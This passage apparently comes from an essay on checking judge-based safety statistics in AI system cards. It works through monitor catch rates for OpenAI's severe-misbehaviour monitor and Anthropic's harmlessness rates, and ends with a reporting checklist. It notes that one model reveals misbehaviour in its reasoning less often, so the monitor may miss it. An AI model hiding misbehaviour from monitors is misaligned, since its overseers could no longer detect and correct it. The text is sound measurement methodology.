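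The September card for GPT-6 Astra gives counts as well as percentages, so it is easier to check. In the replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks described earlier, OpenAI reports 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The one-sided upper limit for 34 flags is about 0.084% of tasks. If every flag is correct, we can conclude that the rate of severe misbehaviour is below 0.1% only if the monitor catches at least 84% of it.

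Results from an earlier version of the monitor give only a rough idea of whether the current one meets that standard. In April, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 card that the earlier version caught 97.6% of cases on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated at severity 3, with ten attempts at each. On 63 borderline transcripts, it caught 69%. A catch rate of 97.6% would put Astra under the limit, with an upper bound of 0.086%, but at 69% the upper bound would be 0.121%, which would leave the question open. When OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate a new kind of failure, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases at that level.

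The monitor may also miss more of Astra's violations than Sol's, because it judges a model's reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. This would explain the whole difference in flags only if the monitor's sensitivity for Astra were less than half its sensitivity for Sol. False flags common to both models would make the required drop larger.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests sent without a system prompt, plus or minus 0.73 percentage points, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs, where many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included practical details. Anthropic says its grading is "deliberately conservative" to let staff see more kinds of failure.

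Strict grading is sensible for finding problems, but it can inflate a violation rate, and the published interval doesn't show by how much. If the written policy allows some of those practical details, part of the apparent decline from Opus 5 comes from the grader. Anthropic's explanation of the flagged responses helps, but a count of how many actually broke the policy would help more.

Rates from difficult tests also need to be labeled as such. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency and mental distress are hard to measure, partly because they appear to be rare. In October, it added tests of how its models handle conversations involving them. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

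### What a report should state

A reader can check a judge-based violation rate if the report states:

- the population, including the dates, exclusions, safeguards and unit counted
- the judge's version, prompt and cut-off, and the version of the policy
- the error table, with all four counts for each model
- the labelling design, including how the analyst chose the outputs and whether labellers saw the judge's verdicts
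- the correction, and why the measured error rates should apply to the target outputs
- an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's errors, along with any limit that the analyst set in advance
- the raw flagged rate, with the number of flags and the number of outputs judged
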